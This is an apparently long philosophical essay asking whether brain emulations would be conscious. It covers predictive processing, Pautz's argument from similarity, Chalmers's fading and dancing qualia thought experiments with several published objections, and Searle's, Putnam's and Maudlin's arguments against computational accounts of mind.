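p(cause | signal) ∝ p(signal | cause) × p(cause)

The probability of a cause, given a signal, is proportional to how well that cause would explain the signal, multiplied by how likely the cause was beforehand. If the brain is estimating a single quantity and the uncertainties follow bell curves, the rule reduces to a correction:

new estimate = prediction + *w* × (signal − prediction)

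The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The weight *w* equals *V*ₚ / (*V*ₚ + *V*ₛ), where *V*ₚ is the variance of the prediction and *V*ₛ that of the signal, so a noisier signal gets less weight. Suppose a patient expects pain of strength 4 and the nerves signal 6. If prediction and signal are equally reliable, *w* is a half and the estimate is 5. If the signal's variance is nine times the prediction's, *w* is a tenth and the estimate is 4.2. This is one way to explain how expecting less pain could make a patient feel less. In *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, Geuter, Boll and colleagues apply the theory to the insula, a region of cortex involved in pain, and distinguish predictive coding there from the encoding of a stimulus's strength.

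The theory explains the odd cases and the ordinary ones in the same way. In sleep, the brain gives almost no weight to signals from the senses, so its predictions go uncorrected and the result is a dream. Llinás and Paré proposed something similar. A phantom limb could be a prediction that no signal from the missing arm corrects, though this is more speculative.

However, predictive processing doesn't show that the brain alone is enough for perception. In waking perception, sensory input still corrects the brain's estimates, and most of the expectations behind those estimates probably come from earlier dealings with the world. Functionalists may like the theory because a computer can calculate the same estimates, but plenty of inference in the brain is unconscious, and the equations don't explain why some of it comes with experience. Even if the brain does carry out these calculations, it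 doesn't follow that anything that carries them out would be conscious.

### Pautz's argument from similarity

A critic can accept all of this about dreams and electrodes and still think ordinary perception works differently. Naïve realists think that when someone sees a ripe tomato in good light, what the experience is like consists in her contact with the tomato and its redness, and the brain's role is to provide that contact. Naïve realism is a form of phenomenal externalism, the view that what an experience is like depends partly on things outside the perceiver. According to another form, the tracking theory, it depends on which external properties the perceiver's inner states have the function of detecting.

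In *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*, the philosopher Adam Pautz argues against naïve realism using only cases of normal perception. He compares the similarities among experiences with those among the external properties that cause them and those among the patterns of brain activity in between. He finds that the similarities among experiences match those in brain activity much better than those in the external properties.

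Smell is his most striking example. The molecule carvone comes in two mirror-image forms. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, although other mirror-image pairs smell alike. Raising the concentration of a substance usually just makes its smell stronger, but sometimes produces a different one. The molecules alone don't explain this pattern. Brain recordings explain it better, because smells that people find similar tend to produce similar brain activity.

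Loudness doesn't simply follow a sound's physical strength either. Two tones close in frequency sound only slightly louder together than one alone, while the loudness of tones further apart adds up. Pautz says that pain follows the firing rates of neurons directly but has a messy relation to the strength, size and duration of the stimulus. Wavelengths of light run in a line from short to long, but people experience hues as a circle in which violet leads back to red. Bohon and colleagues recorded neurons in V4, a visual area, in monkeys. When they plotted how similar the responses to different colours were, the points formed a circle in the order of the colour wheel.

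His argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Similarity in brain activity predicts similarity in experience better than similarity in external properties does.
2. So if two perceivers detect exactly the same external property but process it differently afterwards, they probably have different experiences.
3. The simplest naïve realism implies that they have the same experience, because they are in contact with the same property.
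4. So the simplest naïve realism is probably false.

For example, a food might be poisonous to humans but a staple for some other creature. Both detect the same molecules, but the food smells foul to the human, who recoils, while the other creature's brain responds as a human brain does to something delicious. It is hard to believe that the food smells the same to both.

Pautz holds that experience represents objects as having qualities such as redness or a minty smell, and that the brain determines which ones. If this is true of all experience, two people in exactly the same brain state would have the same experience even if they faced different things. But his evidence most directly supports the weaker claim that the brain contributes more to experience than selecting which properties a person detects, which could be true even if the brain alone were not enough to determine experience.

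### How externalists can reply

The naïve realists Craig French and Ian Phillips accept this contribution. They hold that two people can perceive the same colour in different ways because their brains process it differently. As Pautz interprets their view, the brain and the object jointly determine what the experience is like. Keith Allen suggests instead that the tomato is objectively both red and green, and that differences between brains determine which colour each perceiver sees.

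Pautz replies to French and Phillips with an example in which someone looks at an orange tomato, then at a red one under unusual light that makes it appear the same shade of orange. The viewer would say the two experiences are alike. French and Phillips have to say they differ, because one is an experience of something orange and the other of something red. That seems hard to accept, but people can be wrong about their experiences, and Pautz admits that the viewer's judgement is only a defeasible reason to think the two are alike. If French and Phillips are right, an emulation connected to a simulated garden might have experiences that differ from a real gardener's, even if it reproduced her brain activity exactly and neither could tell the difference.

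Epstein's *In Defense of the Armchair* gives the most detailed criticism of Pautz, although Epstein agrees with him that naïve realism is false. Epstein argues that Pautz's argument depends less on the science than it appears to. His main objection is about how to measure similarity. Pautz says that the light reflected by a blue ball is no more similar to the light from a purple grape than to the light from a green leaf, although blue looks more like purple than like green. Epstein finds that the reflectance curves for the ball and the grape both peak below 500 nanometres and both rise above 40%, while the leaf's does neither. By those measures, the physical similarities match the experienced ones.

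Researchers found a match between brain activity and the experience of smell only by using elaborate statistics. In one study that Pautz cites, average activity in the relevant region did not differ substantially between smells, and only an analysis of complex patterns revealed the similarities. Epstein therefore argues that experience doesn't clearly match brain activity if only simple, natural measures of similarity count, but that if complex measures count too, researchers who searched as hard among external properties would probably find a match there.

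Recent work on smell partly supports him. In *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* (2023), researchers trained a neural network to predict how molecules smell to people. The network's internal map of molecules predicted receptor responses, neural activity and behaviour across nine species, including mosquitoes and mice, better than standard chemical descriptions did, even for species whose ancestors separated up to 500 million years ago. The paper connects the map with metabolism, the chemical reactions living things use to make and break down molecules. There may therefore be a real structure in the chemical world that very different animals have evolved to detect.

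Pautz could answer that the network learned its map from human judgements of smell, so it may have found only whatever makes noses respond alike. Odd cases also remain, since adding one small group of atoms to a molecule can leave its smell unchanged or abolish it, according to *Hierarchies of smell* (2026). But Pautz's claim that no systematic external match exists looks less secure than when he made it.

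The evidence on pain has a different weakness. The neurons Pautz refers to belong to a network called the pain matrix. Soland reports in *Pain Intensities* that harmless stimuli also activate this network, so it isn't specific to pain, although activity in parts of it rises with the strength of a painful stimulus.

Externalists can also try to explain why experience matches brain activity. Epstein describes a version of naïve realism, suggested by some of John Campbell's remarks, on which a brain can put someone in contact with colours only if the similarities among its states have the same structure as the similarities among the colours. If so, we should expect experience to match brain activity well. But a creature with differently structured states might then see no colours at all, even if it sorted objects by colour and talked about how they looked. Epstein considers this a principled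 position, but accepting it means disregarding the behaviour that normally persuades people that someone sees colours.

### From living brains to emulations

Scientists can't observe experience directly, so they rely on what people say and do. Epstein points out that every correlation Pautz cites is strictly a correlation with behaviour, such as judgements that two colours look alike. Drawing a conclusion about experience requires the further assumption that people's behaviour is a reliable guide to it. That assumption is reasonable for a healthy adult looking at coloured chips, but whether an emulation's reports are a guide to any experience is the point in dispute. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, similarly says that a theory of consciousness that made correct predictions about human brains might not make correct ones about machines.

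Ned Block defends the isolation claim. In a passage that Pautz quotes in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, he says that a "tricked" brain in a vat with his present brain activation would have his present experiences, despite having no body. Many philosophers find this obvious. In *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, Pautz agrees with the conclusion but says that it must be established empirically, not by intuition. But the people in the experiments on smell, colour and pain all had bodies and pasts, so the results can't refute someone who, like Fred Dretske and later Michael Tye, thinks that experience depends on an evolutionary history. Studying cortex that has lost its connections to the rest of the brain would test the isolation claim more directly.

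The evidence doesn't test the material claim, because the material never varied. Even when a prosthesis with metal electrodes supplies the current, living cells respond to it. Pautz's correlations involve similarities between patterns of activity, which are a matter of organisation and which a computer could reproduce. But researchers found those patterns only alongside the same kinds of cells and chemicals, so the data can't show whether the patterns would be enough on their own.

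Someone who locates experience inside the head need not be a functionalist. Block defends an identity theory, on which each type of experience is a type of internal physical state, and a computer might lack that state whatever program it ran. The simplest naïve realism puts fewer limits on what a perceiver is made of. Pautz notes that on this view a human and a Martian with very different insides could have the same experience of a tomato, provided that each had some inner state that detected the tomato's properties and played the right general role. A machine with a camera might qualify too. Evidence that perception comes from inside therefore supports the premise that the brain fixes experience, but not the premise that the brain's organisation matters and its material does not. It may even count against the simplest naïve realism, which might have allowed machines to have experiences.

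### Why would brain activity be about anything?

Pautz believes that experience is fixed inside the head. He argues, however, that his own side faces a serious puzzle about how the internal activity that produces the experience of a tomato could also make that experience *about* something round and red.

Suppose a brain forms by accident in a vat, with no past and no body, and its activity exactly matches that of someone looking at a tomato. If the isolation claim is true, the brain has the same experience as that person. The experience presents something round, in the sense that it would be accurate only if a round thing were there. So the brain represents roundness. But round things have never caused its activity, and its activity has never guided a hand around one. The activity seems to have no physical relation to roundness that it doesn't also have to squareness, so it is unclear why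 it represents one shape and not the other.

Tracking theorists say that states of ordinary brains represent round things because they have the function of detecting them, and they deny that the accidental brain represents anything. Pautz can't use this explanation. He concludes that anyone who accepts the isolation claim has to treat this kind of representation as basic, meaning that no physical relation explains it, and he admits that this is unattractive.

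A functionalist might reply that, if someone connected the brain to a body, its activity would curve the fingers to fit a ball. But with different wiring, the same activity would flatten the hand, just as the developer who connected a fly's brain model to *Doom* could choose which neurons fired the gun.

Even a solution to this puzzle would cover only general properties such as shape and colour, but people also dream about particular things. When a woman dreams of her mother, her brain produces the experience without any input from her mother that night. Yet the dream is about her mother and not a stranger who looks exactly like her, and it isn't obvious that anything in that night's brain activity makes it so.

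## Would replacing neurons with equivalent parts leave experience unchanged?

In thought experiments, philosophers can change what a brain is made of while keeping its organisation, which no study of living brains has done. One of the best-known of these thought experiments seems to count against functionalism.

Ned Block imagined organising the population of China to do what a brain does. Each person would play the part of some neurons, listening for radio signals from other people and sending their own according to fixed rules. With the right rules, the population would have the brain's causal organisation. Functionalists seem committed to saying that it could then have a headache of its own, in addition to whatever the people in it were feeling, but this is hard to believe.

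Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to have a headache, and yet they do. He concedes that this produces only a stand-off between intuitions, so he offers two arguments about replacing neurons to break it. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

Both arguments depend on what it means for two systems to share a functional organisation. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on those states. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine how they would behave, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. Without the last condition,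 a sleeping person might count as a functional isomorph of her waking twin. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that functional isomorphs have exactly the same experiences.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, has no experience. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot one neuron at a time. The first chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron it replaced, computes how the neuron would have responded, and releases the same signals. Once the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so only chips at the edge of the silicon region need to handle chemical signals. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. They also replace the glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, if those contribute to the brain's processing.

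Chalmers asks what it would be like to be a system halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game with a headache. If experience fades as the chips go in, he might see pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel only a twinge in his head. But his brain does everything Chalmers's brain would do, so he exclaims at the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgement depends only on how the brain functions, he also judges that the colours are bright. He is conscious and reasons perfectly well, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out.

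The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. A series of possible systems connects the person with Robot. Each differs from the one before by a single neuron, and all have the same organisation.
3. So somewhere along the series, rich experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish at a single step.
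5. If it fades, some systems in the middle are conscious and rational but massively wrong about their own experience.
6. Conscious, rational beings are not that wrong about their own experience.

So Robot has experience after all.

Chalmers defends premise 4 by arguing that a sudden disappearance would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. It would also let surgeons make a whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. In his later essay on uploading, Chalmers adds that surgeons could divide the crucial step into ten smaller ones. Either experience would fade over those ten steps, or it would vanish at one of them, which could be divided again. If it kept vanishing suddenly as the steps got smaller, it would eventually have to depend on a tiny fragment of a neuron.

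Chalmers supports premise 6 by appealing to ordinary cases. Experience fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't judge that she is wide awake. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that they no longer reason properly, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

The surgeons could replace each neuron with a person who has a radio link to the body, instead of with a chip. The series would then end with something very like Block's population, and if the argument is sound, that population has experiences. Chalmers accepts this, but someone who finds it unbelievable could take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

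### Switching between red and blue

The fading argument supports only the conclusion that Robot has *some* experience. Robot might still see blue where the person sees red. The series of systems between them wouldn't rule this out, because those in the middle could see intermediate colours that were just as vivid and just as distinct from one another, and they would not be wrong about very much. Chalmers uses a second argument, known as "dancing qualia", to show that Robot has *the same* experience.

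1. Suppose that a person sees red while a silicon isomorph in the corresponding state sees blue.
2. Divide the series between them into ten stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ.
3. Engineers give one of these systems a silicon copy of the neural circuit in which it differs from the other, and a switch that connects either circuit to the rest of the brain.
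4. Flipping the switch changes the experience, say from red to blue.
5. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person notices nothing and goes on calling the apple red.
6. A rational person who was paying attention would notice so large a change.

So the isomorph sees red too. If this argument works, it also suggests that Robot has some experience, because otherwise a switch could make someone's experience jump from vivid to faint without their noticing.

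Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change all the time. If experience depended on such details, our own colour experiences might be switching back and forth now. He thinks functional organisation is the only principled place to draw the line. But a biological theorist can instead draw it between living neurons and chips, since a neuron that exchanges some of its molecules is still a living neuron.

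Chalmers admits that the switch leaves some loopholes. The isomorph might see a very slightly darker red, or see different colours at the edge of vision, where it isn't paying attention. It might run so much faster or slower than the brain that engineers would have to change the speed of its circuits before swapping them in. And flipping a switch can't give anyone a different past, so the argument doesn't refute the idea that experience depends directly on history. He considers all these possibilities arbitrary or unattractive. He claims only that isomorphs share experiences under the actual laws of nature, not that a difference would be a contradiction, so a dualist could accept his conclusion.

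### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

Both arguments assume a chip that does everything the neuron did. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything but a neuron could do all of that. Multiple realisability is the claim that systems made of very different materials could have the same mental states. Hilary Putnam, who made the idea famous, thought it overwhelmingly probable. Cao argues that the claim looks much less likely now that neuroscientists know more about what neurons do besides firing.

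Neurons change with experience, so a replacement chip would have to alter its own future responses in the same way. Single branches of a neuron may work as separate units. Some messengers, such as nitric oxide, spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour. A replacement would also have to get the timing right. Each of these requirements limits the materials that could be used, and a replacement would have to meet all of them at once. Cao compares this with colour. Being greyish pink isn't one of the brain's functions, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, which would make a green duplicate physically impossible.

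Chalmers answers that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, a silicon isomorph can't exist, and his principle applies only to isomorphs. Cao agrees that her doubts are compatible with the principle. But the principle offers little reassurance to people who hope to become emulations if the only possible isomorphs of a brain are other brains.

The strength of Cao's objection depends on how exact the replacement must be. She notes that simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, so nobody should expect a chip to reproduce every molecular event. But the fading argument doesn't require that much precision. If the chips were only as accurate as the brain's own noise allows, Joe's judgements would differ slightly from those he would otherwise have made, but small random differences wouldn't amount to his noticing that the world had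 gone dim. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrowly defined abilities in other materials, but she doubts that the whole set can be copied.

An emulation also has an easier task than a chip inside a living brain, because it only has to calculate the effects of nitric oxide, not release the gas. So Cao's objection may rule out the surgery without ruling out emulation. But if the surgery is physically impossible, so are the systems in the middle of the series, and it is less clear what we could learn from their supposed experiences. Chalmers responds that gradual replacement must be possible between at least some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those.

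### Searle's three outcomes

John Searle, a critic of functionalism, considered three things that might happen as chips replaced a patient's neurons. The patient's mind might carry on as before, the patient might slowly become paralysed, or their experience might shrink to nothing while their behaviour stayed the same.

Chalmers reasonably sets the paralysis case aside, because chips that paralyse the patient have failed to copy the brain's organisation. Searle's case of the shrinking mind is harder to answer. In it, a patient who is going blind has their vision tested. The doctors hold up something red, and the patient wants to cry out that they can't see anything, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening but can't say so. If that were possible, a patient's experience could fade without the patient being wrong about it.

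Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could account for these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are firing just as they would if the patient were contentedly looking at something red, and Searle can hardly mean that the chips are thinking the horrified thoughts. The patient's amazement would have to occur without any difference in what the brain was doing, which only a very strong kind of dualist could accept. His argument seems right, so anyone who believes that experience would fade has to accept that the subject, like Joe, wouldn't know it was fading.

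### Experience that neither fades nor vanishes at a step

Other critics deny that Chalmers has excluded sudden disappearance. Sebastián and Martínez suppose that *H*, the vividness of an experience, obeys the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, *H* can settle at 1. As *L* falls, so does that level, but only to about 0.7 when *L* reaches −1/4. Below that there is no positive level at which *H* can settle, and it runs down to zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore extinguish a fairly vivid experience without any jump in the underlying law. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that they give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, *H* would still pass through every value on its way down.

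Mogensen offers a different proposal based on vagueness. Suppose that the experience of watching the basketball game is a certain pattern of brain activity, as a biological theorist might say. The surgeons preserve the pattern and change only what it is made of. After a while, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else.

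On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a pale pink one. So nobody in the series is definitely conscious but wrong about what they are experiencing, and no single replacement takes anyone from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it.

Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. If they are right, there is one neuron whose replacement ends the experience. Mogensen argues this is less absurd than it sounds. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter but still describes equally bright socks, until the marks are too faint to be a sentence. Similarly, an experience of bright uniforms might go on representing them as bright until the neural pattern behind it no longer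 counted as an experience.

Vagueness isn't enough by itself, because the surgeons could choose which neurons to replace first. Suppose they begin with all the neurons that carry visual information. If each part of an experience depended only on its own neurons, Joe would then definitely hear the crowd and definitely see nothing, while insisting that he could see. Mogensen needs a second assumption, neural holism, which is the view that patterns of activity in parts of the brain are conscious only because they belong to a larger pattern that combines information from across the brain. On this view, Joe has the whole original experience, including what he sees, while the larger pattern counts as brain activity. When it becomes indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any of the experience. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex are not a counterexample,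 because the larger pattern in their brains contains no visual information.

Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that consciousness can't have borderline cases, because either there is something it is like to be in a state or there isn't. Mogensen replies that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be hard to believe. Besides, what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness isn't vague would come close to assuming that the biological view is false.

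Chalmers accepts a version of holism about experience, with some caveats. Others reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But they should then expect people to have experiences they can't report, as Block thinks happened in Sperling's experiment with letters. That expectation weakens the premise that Joe could not be so wrong about his own experience.

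Mogensen shows that a biological theorist can resist the fading argument without accepting subjects like Joe. But the resulting view is odd. If surgeons replaced a person's visual cortex with silicon and the larger pattern still counted as brain activity, the person would see as vividly as ever, even though silicon did the visual processing. If the surgeons then replaced more neurons elsewhere, it might become indeterminate whether the person had a headache, even if no neuron involved in pain had been touched. Someone drawn to the biological view because living cells seem to have a special power to produce experience may not want to accept either consequence.

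### Whose reports should a sceptic trust?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts that Joe would be badly wrong about his experience, but asks why a sceptic should find this surprising. Chalmers's argument is for people who aren't sure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, just as Chalmers would, but these people don't take its word for it. If they did, they wouldn't need an argument. A system only one neuron away from Robot says the same things, and it would be strange to trust that system and not Robot. One could extend one's trust in Chalmers along the series towards Robot, or one's distrust of Robot towards Chalmers. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer extending the trust, and without one Chalmers's argument fails.

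Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be wrong about his own experience. Suppose, much too simply, that a module in the brain checks on experience by sending queries to other regions, and that the surgeons have replaced the visual region but not the module. When the module sends a query about red, the silicon region returns exactly the signal that the living one would have sent, because the engineers designed it to. The module then reports red whether or not Joe experiences it. He compares this with looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. People's eyesight is reliable in good light, but nobody would be surprised if they took the tree to be green.

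Chalmers argues that nothing is wrong with Joe, since Joe functions exactly as Chalmers does. Block replies, in a 2023 book that Mogensen and Schwitzgebel both cite, that this begs the question. If experience depends on the material, then Joe's introspection is faulty, and his normal organisation doesn't show otherwise. Chalmers can still say that rational people are roughly right about their experience in every familiar case. But everyone in those cases had a brain made of neurons, so a sceptic can accept the generalisation and still deny that it covers Joe.

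I think Schwitzgebel's objection succeeds against the argument as a way of persuading someone neutral. The sceptic's view is still unattractive, because it implies that everything that leads people to judge that they are conscious could keep working while their consciousness faded. Chalmers claims only to have shown that denying his principle has greater drawbacks than one might have expected. Schwitzgebel agrees with the argument's conclusion, but for a different reason. If the universe contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, it would be a remarkable coincidence for humans to be among the few made of material that can support consciousness.

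Functionalists have their own reason to be careful with the premise that if a person's introspective judgements stay the same, so does their experience. Suppose a device replaced the whole visual cortex, with the same inputs and outputs but very different inner workings, perhaps looking up each response in a vast table. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals, so the person would notice nothing. If unchanged judgements guarantee unchanged experience, the inner organisation of the visual cortex makes no difference to what anyone sees. Many functionalists would deny that, but then they have to accept that someone's experience could change while their judgements stayed the same.

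### A change that nobody experiences

Schwitzgebel's objection applies to the dancing argument too, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain the signals that usually go with red. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a separate objection in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They accept that it would be very implausible for someone to experience the colours dancing and report no change, but they deny that anyone in the thought experiment would experience the dancing.

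Van Heuveln and colleagues imagine a man called Bob who has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex and a switch that selects which cortex is connected. "CarboBob" is Bob's body and brain with the original cortex connected, and "SiliBob" is the same body and brain with the silicon one. CarboBob sees a red apple. After someone flips the switch, SiliBob sees a blue one. The two systems' experiences differ, but it doesn't follow that either system has experienced a change. According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Chalmers conflates the two, partly because he describes colours changing before "my eyes", which suggests a single viewer somewhere in the rest of the brain.

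They go on to argue that SiliBob would not experience a change. To notice one, he would have to compare the present blue with a memory of red. But remembering how something looked probably uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and that machinery is in the cortex that has just been swapped. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as blue and notices no difference. They also imagine a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a silicon copy. Nobody would expect the new brain to notice that its colours differed from those of the old one.

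Chalmers anticipated part of this worry. He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because if half were replaced, someone might say that the switch creates a new person, who would have no reason to notice anything. But van Heuveln and colleagues ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change, so the point about memory applies even if Bob is one person throughout.

A defender could avoid relying on memory by having the switch affect only half of the visual field. Bob would then see an apple that was red on one side and blue on the other, and would sincerely judge it to be the same colour all over. This repairs the argument, but only by making it depend on the same premise as the fading argument, that an attentive person can't be so wrong about a present experience. Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was stronger, but according to Mogensen, he now thinks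 the fading argument is.

### From chips to software

If both arguments work, a brain made of chips has the same experiences as the brain it replaced. Each chip is a separate piece of hardware that receives signals from particular other chips and sends signals to others, as the neuron it replaced did. But most people who expect to build emulations intend to run them on general-purpose computers, where each processor would calculate the states of many neurons in turn and store the results in memory. No lasting piece of hardware would need to correspond to any one neuron.

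Chalmers thinks that gradual replacement can also cross this gap. In his essay on uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it behaves and takes its place, sending the calculations by radio to a computer outside the head. Other devices replace the remaining neurons in the same way until the computer does all the calculations. He then imagines the people who stood in for neurons in the version based on Block's population gradually taking over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. Chalmers holds that if the system's causal organisation survived, even if only among marks on paper, the system would still have the original experiences, but the person doing the work would not.

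The condition about causal organisation matters because an emulation might not meet it. While part of the brain is still alive, the computer's outputs make real neurons fire, so it clearly has some of the effects that the missing neurons had. Once the last neuron is gone, one emulated neuron affects another only when a processor reads a number from memory and writes a new one. Chalmers notes that a simulated computer is a computer, although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and concludes that a simulation keeps any property that depends on organisation alone. His conclusion applies to an emulation only if the emulation really has the brain's causal organisation. Someone who doubts that it does could accept every step of the argument about chips and still agree with the critics who call an emulation a mere simulation.

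## Is a simulated brain only a description of a brain?

Critics who call an emulation a mere simulation usually argue by analogy. A computer can model a rainstorm drop by drop without getting anything wet, and a model of photosynthesis makes no glucose. They conclude that a computer could likewise model a brain neuron by neuron without producing any experience. The philosopher John Searle made this comparison in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, writing that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood.

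The analogy fails for properties that depend only on organisation. Chalmers's example is a simulated computer, which really is a computer. The analogy therefore counts against emulation only if experience is more like wetness than like computing, and critics need a further argument to show that.

### The Chinese Room

Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the book's rules for which shapes to copy out in response to which others, and the rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

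One reply to Searle in effect proposes an emulation, a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by imagining that the man in the room, instead of shuffling symbols, operates a huge system of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons, with a valve for every synapse. He follows rules for opening and closing the valves, and eventually the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the objection that the man and the pipes *together* understand it, Searle replied that the man could memorise the whole arrangement and do the "firings" in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese.

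Defenders of emulation reply that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system rather than in the man, since a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. Chalmers imagined one person keeping written records of every neuron's state, and held that any experiences would belong to the system, not to that person. The man's ignorance of Chinese is therefore weak evidence about whether the system understands it. The remaining objection is the intuition that pipes couldn't understand anything, which leads to the same stand-off as Block's story about the population of China.

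Searle made two claims, which have different implications for emulation. One is that rules based only on the shapes of symbols do not determine what the symbols are about. Someone could accept this and still expect an emulation to have experiences, or think that its states would get their content from its interactions with the world.

The other claim is about causal powers. Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, but that a thinking machine needs "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains" (quoted in Bishop and Nasuto, 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism*). The pipes copy the pattern in which the neurons fire but, according to Searle, leave out the power to produce a mind.

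Functionalists can accept the words that Bishop and Nasuto quote. A neuron has many causal powers. It makes other neurons fire, warms the tissue around it and adds to the weight of the head. Functionalists hold that only powers like making other neurons fire matter, and that parts of a computer could have equivalents. Searle denied this, but he left it to neuroscientists to discover which powers produce the mind.

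### Could a rock run the same program?

Searle later argued that a computer doesn't have a program the way it has a weight. People can read the same voltages as different symbols, so physics alone doesn't determine which program the machine is running. If he was right, an emulation would have the brain's organisation only because its users interpret it that way.

Hilary Putnam had already made this worry precise by arguing that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose a program alternates between two states, *A*, *B*, *A*, *B*, and we record a rock's exact physical condition at four successive moments. The four conditions all differ because the rock constantly exchanges heat and light with its surroundings. If *A* stands for the first or third condition and *B* for the second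 or fourth, the rock has run the program under this mapping. The same method works for one run of an emulation. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, and any mapping counted as running it, a rock would have every experience that a computer could.

Philosophers call this the problem of triviality. Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened from other states or with other inputs, and the mapping for the rock doesn't cover those cases. He found that this requirement was not quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial can meet it for any program that takes no input if someone matches each dial setting to a different possible history. So Chalmers also required the program's state to have parts, with a separate part of the machine corresponding to each. The state of an emulation has billions of parts that must affect one another as the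 program's rules prescribe, and nothing in a rock does this.

### Olympia and the machinery that never moves

According to Chalmers's reply, whether a system runs a program depends partly on what would have happened if things had gone differently. In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that this dependence creates a problem if consciousness depends on running a program.

Maudlin started with a computer that supposedly has an experience while it runs a certain program on a certain input. He then designed a second machine, Olympia, that goes through a matching sequence of states in a trivial way. An armature moves along a row of water troughs, and at each one it makes the change the computer would have made at that step. Olympia can't do anything else, so by Chalmers's standard it isn't running the program.

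A copy of the original computer can be connected to each trough, ready to take over if the trough is not in the expected state. With these copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it *is* running the program. On the actual input, though, every trough is as expected and the copies never move. If someone jams them, Olympia stops running the program, although everything that happens in it stays the same.

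So either the armature's simple movement is enough for the experience, or the experience depends on machinery that stays inactive throughout. Maudlin found both options hard to believe. He held that what someone experiences at a given time should depend only on the physical activity at that time, and concluded that this principle is incompatible with the claim that consciousness depends on running the right program.

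Functionalists can reject the principle. Jamming the attached computers is a physical change, so the two versions of Olympia do differ. But functionalists then have to accept that a change to an idle part could end an experience without altering any of the machine's activity.

### Playing back a brain

A similar problem arises for recordings. Suppose engineers log every change in each artificial neuron of an electronic brain while it sees a sunset. They then build a second brain in which each neuron repeats the changes logged for its counterpart in the first. The second brain goes through the same activity, but its neurons don't affect one another.

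The engineers could also turn the first brain into the second by replacing its neurons one at a time while showing it the same sunset again. Its behaviour would be the same at every stage. This variation on Chalmers's fading argument, inspired by Bishop's work, seems to show that the experience could not fade along the way. But the series ends with a recording, and most functionalists don't think a recording is conscious.

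A defender of Chalmers can answer that replacing a neuron with an equivalent chip preserves the brain's organisation, whereas replacing it with a recording destroys part of that organisation. A subject with half their neurons replaced by recordings would say "What a lovely sunset" even if someone had switched the screen off. Such a subject isn't really judging anything, so it would not be surprising if they were wrong about their experience. This is a good answer, but it makes the quality of someone's reasoning depend on what they would have said in circumstances that never arose, and Maudlin objected to exactly this kind of dependence.

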